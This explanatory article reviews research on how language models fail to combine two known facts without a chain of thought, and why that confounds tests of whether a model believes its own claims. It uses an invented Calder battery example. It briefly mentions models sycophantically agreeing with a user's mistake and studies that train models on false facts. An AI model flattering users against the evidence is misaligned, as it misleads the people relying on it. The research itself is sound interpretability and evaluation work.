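# The two-hop curse and compositional failures as a confound in tests of whether language models believe what they say

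## What does a belief-propagation test measure, and how can it mislead?

A belief-propagation test checks whether a large language model believes a claim it makes. The researcher asks about things that would follow if the claim were true, rather than about the claim itself. Answers that fit the claim count as evidence that the model believes it, and answers that do not fit suggest that the model repeats the claim without believing it.

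These tests are relevant to biased claims, which a model makes because of a pressure other than evidence, such as flattery of a user, an assigned role or slanted training data. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model that agrees with a user's mistake has not necessarily come to judge the user's answer correct. They add that researchers have to look for further evidence in the model's behaviour, since nobody can directly establish what it thinks. The model's answers to questions about what follows from a claim can provide some of that evidence.

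The evidence is hard to interpret, however, because language models often fail to draw consequences even from facts they have no reason to reject. A model can state each of two facts correctly and still wrongly answer a question that requires both. So when an expected consequence does not appear, the model may lack the belief, or it may have the belief and fail to reason from it.

### Why researchers look at consequences

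The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes several theories, including two that tie belief to its consequences. Representationalists hold that a believer has a mental representation of the claim, which must be available for any relevant inference. Dispositionalists hold that believing a claim consists in being disposed to assent when somebody states it, to show surprise if it turns out false, to rely on it in making plans, and to accept a further claim once shown that it follows. A belief-propagation test is stricter than this last condition because the model has to find the implication without being shown it.

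Work on language models has taken over the same idea. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) names use among its criteria for calling an internal state of a model a belief, next to accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned use into a set of experiments. They trained models on false claims and wanted to know whether the result was belief or "mere parroting". One of the claims was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. The researchers then gave the model three kinds of work:

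- practical tasks to which the claim is relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven;
- questions about direct consequences that never mention the claim, such as which safety rules about temperature a commercial bakery needs;
- rough numerical estimates several steps away from the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

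A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers skipped responses that were too ambiguous to sort.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use the same three kinds of work to measure whether a model uses a fact or only repeats it. They use "believe" to mean that the model behaves as if it believed the fact, and they warn that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a model that believes a fact from one that has learned to follow it.

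Belief-propagation tests assume that a language model's answers are consistent enough for one belief to show up in many of them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested that assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 requests, some for a probability and some for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number representing the model's view of the case, then tried to predict the other answers from it. For the most capable models, predictions based on this number ranked the other answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models.

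The result supports the general approach, at least for strong models. But Smolin and Wilder's requests all concerned the same unknown, and the prompt described the case. A belief-propagation test is often harder because the model also has to recall a second fact and combine it with the claim. The result does not settle whether the approach works for these harder tests.

### The Calder battery

In an invented example, a company trains a model on promotional texts which say that a product called the Calder battery uses sodium. Texts from earlier in the model's training said that the battery uses lithium. The model now answers "sodium" when asked what the battery uses. To test whether it believes this, a researcher asks, "What is the atomic number of the element in the Calder battery?" The model should answer 11, the atomic number of sodium, if it believes the claim, and 3, the atomic number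 of lithium, if it does not. Here 3 is the old answer, meaning the one that would be right if the promotional claim were false.

This is a two-hop question, which means that answering it takes two facts in sequence. The first hop leads from the Calder battery to sodium, and the second leads from sodium to 11. Sodium is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write such questions as one function inside another, y = g(f(x)). Here x is the Calder battery, f gives the element in a battery, and g gives the atomic number of an element. The promotional texts change f(x) from lithium to sodium and leave g unchanged.

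A model can get from x to y by writing out its steps before the answer (chain of thought) or by answering at once and doing any reasoning inside the network (latent reasoning). *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question of who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". With a chain of thought, the model first writes that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Without one, it must go straight to Yoko Ono, and models fail at this much more often. In the Calder case, a model that has written "sodium" only needs to recall one familiar fact about sodium, while a model that must reply with a bare number has to do both hops internally.

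### Four explanations of the answer "3"

Suppose that the model replies "3". At least four explanations are possible:

- The model does not believe the claim. It produces "sodium" when a question resembles the promotional texts, and otherwise goes by lithium.
- The model believes the claim but does not combine it with the atomic number of sodium.
- The model does not know the atomic number of sodium, or cannot recall it in this setting.
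- The model holds the claim alongside the older fact, and the question retrieves the older one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ways a mind might store its beliefs. If beliefs are like a map, moving a mountain automatically changes its distance from everything else on the map. If beliefs are like sentences, changing "15 km north of the river" to "20 km north of the river" changes no other sentence, and the believer still has to work out the consequences. Someone whose beliefs are like sentences can therefore sincerely accept a new fact and still give old answers to questions that depend on it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports something similar in language models, which could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday but failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. This failure is called the two-hop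 curse, in which a model cannot combine, by latent reasoning, two facts that it learned separately and can state individually.

If a model fails to combine the two facts but still answers 3 rather than some random number, it has probably used a shortcut, a way of reaching an answer without combining them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A model may have seen the subject and the answer together so often that one prompts the other, as "Scarlett Johansson" may prompt "United States" whatever the question was. Or the wording of the question may suggest a common answer regardless of the subject. Either could produce a 3 in the Calder case. An old data sheet may have mentioned the Calder battery and lithium's atomic number on the same page, and such a direct link can survive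 a change in what the model says about the battery's chemistry. Texts about batteries also mention lithium more than any other element, so "atomic number" and "battery" might be enough to yield 3 even for a battery the model had never read about.

Yang and colleagues guard against the second kind of shortcut by removing the subject from the question and discarding the item if the model still gives the answer. A researcher could do the same here by asking for the atomic number of the element in "the battery", without naming it. If the model still answers 3, its original answer is weak evidence of what it believes about the Calder battery in particular.

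Shortcuts can also produce false successes. If one of the promotional brochures printed the number 11 beside the product's name, the model could answer 11 without any reasoning from sodium. Balesni and colleagues warn researchers against both spurious successes and spurious failures. A model may also reason correctly from a claim it does not believe. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in the prompt of an ordinary model, and when the model went along with one, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from.

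A more ordinary problem is that the model may lack the second fact, and the same problem arises with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep off water. Leaving the umbrella at home therefore doesn't show that they expect a dry day. The obvious check for a language model is to ask separately for the atomic number of sodium. Most models would pass, but for less familiar facts one correct answer may not be enough. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model that answers a sub-question once may still be unable to reproduce the fact within a longer chain. Its protocol therefore breaks each question into single facts and matching sub-questions, and counts a wrong final answer as a failure of combination only if the model has passed checks on both.

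The remaining explanation is that the model holds both facts, in which case the question of whether it believes the new one may not have a yes-or-no answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes theories on which a mind keeps its beliefs in separate fragments, so that a change to one belief need not alter others that are logically related to it. Slocum and colleagues observed roughly this behaviour. A model they had trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Whether such a model believes the law depends on which of the two settings matters to the person asking. In the Calder case, a model that holds both facts but retrieves the older one completes both hops correctly, from the battery to lithium and from lithium to 3. A model that never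 believed the promotional texts does the same, so a single reply cannot distinguish the two.

The direction of the question also matters. A researcher who asked which battery uses the element with atomic number 11 would encounter the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B.

### The compositionality gap and the compositional baseline

Researchers measure failure to combine with the compositionality gap. This is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single facts correctly:

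compositionality gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single facts right)

If a model knows both facts for 80 questions out of 100, and answers 48 of those 80 correctly when it has to combine them, the gap is 32 out of 80, or 40%. The calculation excludes the 20 questions for which the model lacks a fact. Press and colleagues first measured the gap in 2022, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that models of the GPT-3 family consistently failed to combine facts that they could supply separately. Shortcuts may have raised those models' scores. Yang and colleagues later searched a large public collection of training text and found that the subject and answer appeared together at least once for 85% of the celebrity questions.

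The researcher cannot assume that a gap measured on questions about celebrities also holds for the Calder claim. Models combine some kinds of facts far better than others, and the model learned the Calder claim in an unusual way, from promotional texts that contradict something it had read before. The researcher needs a compositional baseline, which is the rate at which the same model draws the same kind of consequence from claims whose acceptance is not in doubt. One way to get it is to train the model on a matched control claim, a neutral claim in the same form and in the same sort of text. For instance, the company's texts might say that another invented product, the Marlow battery, uses potassium. Nobody has a motive to slant that claim, and nothing in the earlier training contradicts it. The researcher then asks for the atomic number of the element in the Marlow battery, which is 19.

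Suppose the model answers 19 in nine trials out of ten, but answers 11 for the Calder battery in only one out of ten. Failure to combine is then a poor explanation of the old answer, so the researcher can consider the other explanations, that the model does not believe the claim or that the question retrieves the older fact. If the model answers 19 in only two trials out of ten, its many 3s for the Calder battery are very weak evidence about belief, because it does hardly better with a claim it has no reason to reject.

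Baselines as low as the second do occur. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, harmless invented facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. They then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. The model answered more than 99% of direct questions about the invented facts correctly, but only about 20% of the two-hop questions when it could not write out its steps. Part of the shortfall arose because the model knew only about 65% of the real facts it needed. Even so, a researcher who took its wrong answers as disbelief would have concluded that the model rejected most of what it had just learned.

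The baseline also has to match the test in whether the model can use a chain of thought. Models combine facts much more reliably with one, so a baseline that allowed it would overstate what the model can do in a test that didn't, and a failure to combine facts would look like disbelief.

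## How often do models fail to combine two facts they know?

Even when a language model can state both facts, its success on two-hop questions without a chain of thought ranges from about 1% to more than 90%. The rate depends heavily on how the model got the facts. Models usually do worst with two facts learned from separate texts late in training, better when at least one fact comes from their main training, and best when the prompt supplies both. Using the wrong one of these rates as the compositional baseline for a belief-propagation test can reverse the result.

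### Two invented facts learned separately

Some of the lowest success rates come from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. Balesni and colleagues used it to teach facts about fictional characters to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each set of facts linked three names. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born. Because the researchers invented the links, the models could not have learned the answer, or a shortcut to it, in their earlier training.

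The researchers made 693 of these triplets. For 450 of them, the training data contained both the single facts and the two-hop question, so that the models could learn the general skill of combining facts. Some of the answers to these questions spelled out the reasoning, and others gave only the result. For the other 243 triplets, the models saw only the single facts in training, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased every question and answer in 30 ways, because varied wording helps a model learn the fact itself rather than just a sentence that states it.

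All four models learned the single facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. GPT-4o did worse at this than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches new facts. Without written steps, all four scored at chance.

Accuracy can miss partial progress, since a model might give the right city slightly more probability but still rank another city above it. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the loss on the test answers, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. They compared this with the loss when the answers were shuffled at random among the questions. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the models had not learned even a weak connection between Russ and Showing.

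Llama 3 8B stayed at chance when the researchers removed the written-out examples from its training, and when they trained it on single facts only. Two interventions inside the network, one on where it stored the facts and one on how it represented the bridge entity, also failed.

A belief-propagation test that uses only invented facts would have the same problem. If the promotional texts said that the Calder battery uses a fictional element, and other texts gave the element's atomic number, a wrong answer about the battery would be almost no evidence of whether the model believed the promotional texts.

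The experiment is limited because each bridge entity appeared in only two facts and at most one kind of combined question, whereas a real city or chemical element appears in many. The models also date from 2024, and none is close to the strongest models of 2026.

### Conditions in which fine-tuned models succeed

Balesni and colleagues then changed how the model received the facts. In one version, each training document stated both facts of a triplet. In another, they did not fine-tune the model, and the prompt listed the facts of the relevant triplet and ten others in random order. In both versions, Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps.

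However, the success with shared documents may come from a shortcut rather than reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model that reads about Russ and Showing in the same document can learn a direct link between them. Accuracy held up when the text between the two facts gave irrelevant details about the couple, such as their heights and climbing trips, but dropped when it covered three other couples. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss remained slightly better than chance.

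Questions that join one invented fact to one real fact give stronger evidence of reasoning. The experiment with fictional people and their favourite programming languages used such questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. The experiment covered 17 kinds of invented fact, including favourite languages and countries of birth, and 63 kinds of question about the real entities. The training texts never linked the fictional people to the answers, so the model had to use the bridge entity to do better than chance.

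The model knew only about 65% of the real facts. If nearly all of its correct answers involved facts it knew, it combined them in roughly 20 ÷ 65, or 31%, of the possible cases, which would make the compositionality gap about 69%. Both estimates are rough because they come from averages, and accuracy varied a great deal with the type of bridge entity and answer.

It is not clear why one real fact makes so much difference. The two experiments used different training settings, but Balesni and colleagues found in preliminary runs that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not account for the gap.

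The half-real result helps explain why the paper changed its name. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) first published it as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and its abstract reported that models "completely fail" at part of the task. The 2025 version, more cautiously titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, keeps the negative result for pairs of invented facts but concludes that language models are capable of latent two-hop reasoning. The term "two-hop curse" still describes the result for the invented triplets, but it is misleading as a general law about language models.

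### Whether training has already combined the facts

In the experiment with 693 triplets, the facts about the 243 held-out triplets never appeared in a combined question during training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim and colleagues tested whether seeing facts combined in training matters. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, and with one friend and one enemy, and trained small models from scratch on them. The models therefore learned the facts in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, so the results do not depend on some peculiarity of facts learned later.

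The researchers divided the people in the training text into two groups. The text contained biographies of both groups, but only the first group also had combined statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. After training on single questions, the models correctly answered 97% of single questions about the second group but only about 1% of two-hop questions.

Adding combined statements to the training text raised two-hop accuracy for people in the first group to as much as 76%, even on questions the researchers had left out of the later practice. For people in the second group, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% in all nine formats. Some formats also damaged the models' knowledge of the second group, lowering accuracy on single facts to as little as 37%, so lack of knowledge explains part of the failure in those formats. It cannot explain the failure in the format that produced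 the 76%, because the models still correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about the second group.

The wording of the combined statements made a large difference. Statements that left out the friend's name, as a two-hop question does, raised accuracy to 54% when written as ordinary sentences and to 71% when written as structured records. Statements that named the friend had almost no effect on their own, leaving accuracy at 2%. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 or 2% for everyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a method they could apply to anyone. The 76% is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it first appears.

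These were very small models, with between 124 million and 774 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Without combined statements in the training text, the larger models did no better on two-hop questions than the smaller ones. The researchers argue that more parameters cannot make up for a missing kind of training text. They leave open whether long natural documents, which often mention related facts together, could take the place of combined statements.

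Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the roles of the two facts separately. They trained a small network on facts with no real-world meaning and included combined questions for only some of them. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in other combined questions, eventually even if the first fact had appeared only on its own. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long the training lasted.

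The pattern may help to explain Balesni and colleagues' result for questions in which only one of the two facts was real. The real fact came second in those questions, and ordinary text probably uses many real facts in combination with others. For instance, a document might mention the creator of the language a well-known program was written in, without naming the language. Researchers cannot easily check this for commercial models, because the companies do not publish their training text.

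If the same asymmetry holds in large models, the Calder question is the easier kind, because the doubtful claim, that the battery uses sodium, supplies the first fact and familiar chemistry supplies the second. A question that needed the new claim as the second fact would be harder. For example, slanted texts might give sodium a false melting point, and the researcher might ask for the melting point of the metal in table salt. Zhang and colleagues' network failed when the facts were arranged this way. That network had only eight layers, so its failure doesn't predict how a large model would do, but it is a reason to measure the baseline separately for each arrangement.

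### Real facts and shortcuts

Questions about real facts are closer to the way people use language models, but the researcher no longer controls what the model has read. Balesni and colleagues gave 19 models a sample of 1,500 such questions, including who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians. They counted only questions for which the model could answer both parts, and excluded those it could answer from a fragment of the question. The models did much better with a chain of thought than without one. The difference may shrink as models grow, but many of the models had zero accuracy without a chain of thought in most categories of question.

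Yang and colleagues took more care to exclude shortcuts, and found that success on the remaining questions depended strongly on the type of bridge entity. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Their question about Scarlett Johansson is of the harder type, because it asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born. The bridge in the Calder question is a chemical element, and the researcher can't infer a success rate for elements from either figure.

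*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a much smaller test of three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The models correctly answered 19 or 20 of 20 single questions at each hop, but only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. Twenty questions are too few to establish a rate. Some of them also allow shortcuts. For example, a model could get from the Eiffel Tower to Paris without using the intermediate step, France, because the tower is in Paris.

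The typical error in this test was to answer with the bridge entity. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model might reply "Denmark". In the Calder case, the same error would be to reply "sodium" when asked for an atomic number. A researcher who marked this only as wrong would lose useful evidence, because the model used the promotional claim for the first hop but did not complete the second. A reply of "lithium" would be equally incomplete, but would be evidence that the model had not used the claim.

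Some apparent failures to combine two facts may also be failures to recall the facts themselves, a problem *Composition Collapse* warns about. This is probably most common with obscure facts and small models.

### Newer and larger models

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results from testing several more recent models on real facts. Most of his questions link unrelated facts through a number. For example, one question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Tesla's age at death and radon are unlikely to appear together in a model's training data, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

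Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, correctly answered 99.7% of the single questions, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing, so lack of knowledge was not its main difficulty.

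The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include the benefit of filler tokens. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. They provide no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before replying.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
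| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Opus 4 almost doubled its two-hop score with no change in its knowledge and no written reasoning. Gains this large make it harder to say that a model combines facts at a single rate.

The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt began the model's reply for it, put 20 solved examples in the prompt, and marked a response as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The model might still have reasoned without the service returning the text. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that something like this had greatly inflated the scores, partly because Gemini still failed at four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped. The unusual procedure might instead have lowered its scores.

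Opus 4 outperformed the newer Opus 4.5 on these questions. The choice of facts also mattered. On a set of two-hop questions that Greenblatt expected to involve more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, nearly closing the gap between them. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini knows award winners unusually well, and the set of familiar facts left out the questions about awards.

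He also compared questions that require facts in sequence with questions whose facts can be recalled independently. Opus 4.5 added two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, with 85.7% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% on the same task. A researcher who used sums of recalled numbers to measure the baseline would therefore greatly overestimate how well Opus 4.5 answers questions in which each step depends on the previous answer.

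Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler tokens also help some open models. They asked two-hop questions, such as what letter ends the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3, from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2, and from 43% to 47% in Qwen 3 480B. Filler before the question did not help on their tasks, and in their tests on sums, a scrambled sequence helped less than an orderly one.

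Their results show a different order of difficulty from Greenblatt's. DeepSeek V3 did fairly well on the letters of capital cities, but without filler it got only 21% of questions right when it had to add the atomic numbers of two elements. Opus 4.5 did much better on sums of recalled facts than on questions in sequence. The prompts and questions differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that a type of question that is easy for one model can be hard for another.

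*ImplicitHop* (2026) compares how well models combine facts from memory and facts given in the prompt. It tested three models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off. When the models had to recall facts from Wikidata, they correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions and no more than 12% of questions with four or more hops, even though they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, all three models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% and the other two models fell to chance. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, accuracy at six hops was between 36% and 71%.

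The same work includes a test on artificial networks of connected points. The three models correctly named a neighbour of a given point 99 to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern, so greater size did not remove the difficulty in this test.

Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. The prompt had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that one person shared a birth year with another, and the last asked for a birth year that the model had to find through one of these links. No model reliably beat the one-in-three success rate of guessing with any of the wordings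 tested. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size as the largest of these models, had some success when Balesni and colleagues put invented facts in its prompt, so the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation.

The strongest models of 2026 may do much better than Gemini 3 Pro. Informal tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, suggest that it can answer some questions with four or five hops without written reasoning, even when some of the facts are fairly rare. The same tests put its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about two or three hops. They did not use Greenblatt's questions, so their results cannot be added to his series of scores. But they do make it unsafe to cite a failure rate from 2024 as the reason such a model fails to draw a consequence of what it says it believes.

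### Why a tester cannot borrow a published rate

Suppose the researcher in the Calder case asks the question in 100 different wordings, and 15 of them produce the answer 11. If the baseline were 60%, like Gemini 3 Pro's score on two hops, 15% would be far too low to be explained by a failure to combine facts. If the baseline were 20%, like Llama 3 8B's score on half-real questions, the model would be using the Calder claim almost as often as it uses claims it has no reason to reject. The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions, and neither came from the model, the question or the training texts that the researcher is studying.

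The matched control claim about the Marlow battery avoids this problem if it takes the same place in the question as the Calder claim and its texts contain the same kinds of detail. If the Calder texts mention atomic numbers and the Marlow texts do not, a shortcut could help with only one of the claims.

Small differences between prompts can affect accuracy as much as differences between models. Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums of recalled facts rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when Greenblatt repeated the question five times in a prompt without solved examples. If the researcher repeated the questions when measuring the baseline but asked about the Calder battery only once, accuracy could differ by 20 percentage points even if the model accepted both claims equally.

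## Why can a model state a fact and fail to reason from it?

A language model only has to produce the right word at the end of its computation to say that the Calder battery uses sodium. If it is asked for the element's atomic number and must answer without first writing out "sodium", it has to identify sodium partway through the computation, early enough and in a form that later layers can use to look up the number. Training on the promotional texts rewards the model for saying "sodium" but may do little to help it use that fact in reasoning.

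Researchers disagree about where the process breaks down. Some think the network computes the bridge entity too late, while others think it represents the entity in the wrong form. The cause matters for belief-propagation tests because some of these failures make a model give the old answer, as it would if it had never accepted the claim.

### Two lookups in one pass

These models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers (Llama 3 8B has 32). A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden states using information from earlier tokens and facts stored in the layer's weights. After the final layer, the hidden state of the last token determines what the model writes next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

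Suppose the model has to complete the sentence "The atomic number of the element in the Calder battery is". The early layers must identify the element as sodium at the token "battery", the middle layers must pass this result to the last token, "is", and later layers must look up sodium's atomic number there. Within a forward pass, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. If the network stores atomic numbers only in its early layers but doesn't identify sodium until the middle ones, it can't look up sodium's atomic number in that pass.

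A chain of thought avoids the problem. Once the model has written "sodium", the word enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer is available for looking up the number.

### Arriving at the bridge entity too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this sequence in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They generated about 82,000 two-hop questions from Wikidata. For each model, they removed questions it could answer without the subject or the first relation. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could state both facts.

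To find out what a hidden state represents, the researchers copied it into a separate prompt. The prompt contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and the copied state replaced the next name. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, they concluded that the state represented him. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could first read the bridge entity at about layer 9 on average, at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the final answer at about layer 13 or 14, at the last token. When the model answered wrongly, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later.

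That delay suggested that the model was running out of layers. But the bridge entity appeared later in incorrectly answered cases for only four of the six models, and slightly earlier for the other two.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same token, then letting the forward pass continue. This gives the model more layers but no new information. It corrected 32 to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the token. These figures probably overstate how many failures come from timing alone, because the researchers counted a case as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. Even so, the model evidently had the knowledge it needed in many of these cases. Biran and colleagues suggested that the failures might reflect an inherent limitation of transformers.

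Balesni and colleagues argue that layer order cannot be the whole explanation. If a network stored facts evenly across its layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so two-hop accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the network stores some facts more than once. Yet all four of their models scored at chance on invented triplets such as Russ, Hay and Showing. This estimate assumes an even spread, however, and if fine-tuning puts most new facts into the same few layers, far fewer pairs would be in a usable order.

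To make the model store the first facts in earlier layers than the second, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B in stages. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay, and then only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, such as that Hay was born in Showing. They then trained all the layers on questions that combined both facts for other triplets of entities, and ran the whole cycle twice to limit forgetting. The loss on the held-out two-hop answers fell slightly, but accuracy without written steps did not improve. Training in stages also weakened the model's recall of single facts and its written reasoning, which complicates the result, but the experiment still indicates that storing the facts in the right order is not sufficient.

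A different objection is that the network may not work through a question in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, read hidden states in the same way as Biran and colleagues, but used questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at about layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the end of the subject's name only between layers 5 and 6. A network that resolved the hops strictly in order could not produce the answer before the first bridge.

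Liu and colleagues propose that early layers loosely recall many facts related to the words of the question, and that later layers select the answer from them. On this account, a model that knows both facts can fail because it recalls too little when given the combined question, or because it does not select strongly enough. For example, the words "atomic number" and "battery" might bring up lithium's 3 in the early layers before the network has identified which element the Calder battery uses.

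They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, so their result does not rule out an orderly sequence in the Calder case. They also tested only two fairly small models. Researchers can sometimes read an entity from a hidden state even if the network does not use it.

### Learning a fact as an output

Balesni and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call speculation. A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce Hay as an output. When it trains on "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to Hay as an input. A two-hop question requires Hay to serve as both in a single pass, but the hidden state that leads the model to output "Hay" may not be one that later layers can use to look up facts about Hay. Similarly, the promotional texts train the model to output "sodium", but it has learned to recall chemistry facts when "sodium" is in its input.

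This would explain why writing out the steps helps so much, since the model's output then becomes part of its input. The explanation fits less well with the questions that combine an invented fact with a real one, because the model answered some of them correctly even though it had learned the invented fact only as an output.

They also tried to train the network to represent the bridge entity directly. They added a second training target for the hidden state at layer 10 of Llama 3 8B, on the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. The hidden state had to predict the entity's name in one version, and in the other it had to resemble the list of numbers that the network uses for that name as input.

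Neither version improved two-hop accuracy. The model met the target almost perfectly on the training questions but did little better than chance on new ones. Since it mostly failed to represent the bridge entity correctly on the test questions, we can't tell from this experiment what would happen if it succeeded. The researchers also point out that their target rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity but not for using it to look up anything else.

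### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues investigated why their eight-layer network could not use a fact as the second hop if that fact had appeared only on its own in training. In two-hop questions, the network identified the bridge entity at layer 5. For single-fact questions, it had already found the answer by that layer, and the upper layers only converted the answer into a word. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear formula to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. The formula was almost exact for single-fact questions and much less accurate for two-hop questions, in which the upper layers still had to look up the second fact.

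Training on single facts therefore never requires the upper layers to look anything up. They learn to do so only for facts that appear as the second hop of combined questions. If the same is true of large models, a model that recalls sodium's atomic number when it reads the word "sodium" can answer the Calder question only if its upper layers also have something like their own copy of that fact, which they can retrieve from an internal representation of sodium. They are more likely to have a copy of a common fact like this than of an obscure one.

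Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, after normal training, they trained only the upper layers on the facts that had appeared alone, presenting these facts as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. In the second, they trained a network whose top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, so a forward pass ran through the same layers twice. The network could therefore look up the same facts in both halves of the pass.

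The looped network answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was missing from the training questions that combined two facts, and 84% when both facts were missing. With a more modern design and facts in natural language, the figures were 74% and 62%. All of these networks were small, and the researchers trained them from scratch.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, kept the ordinary design but added a training example for each bridge entity that maps the entity to itself, as if the network had to answer "sodium" with "sodium". They call this an identity bridge. Small transformers trained only on single facts failed to combine them. Those trained on the extra examples as well combined facts almost perfectly in the simplest setting, where each subject belonged to one two-hop chain, but their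 accuracy fell steadily as the number of chains per subject rose to nine.

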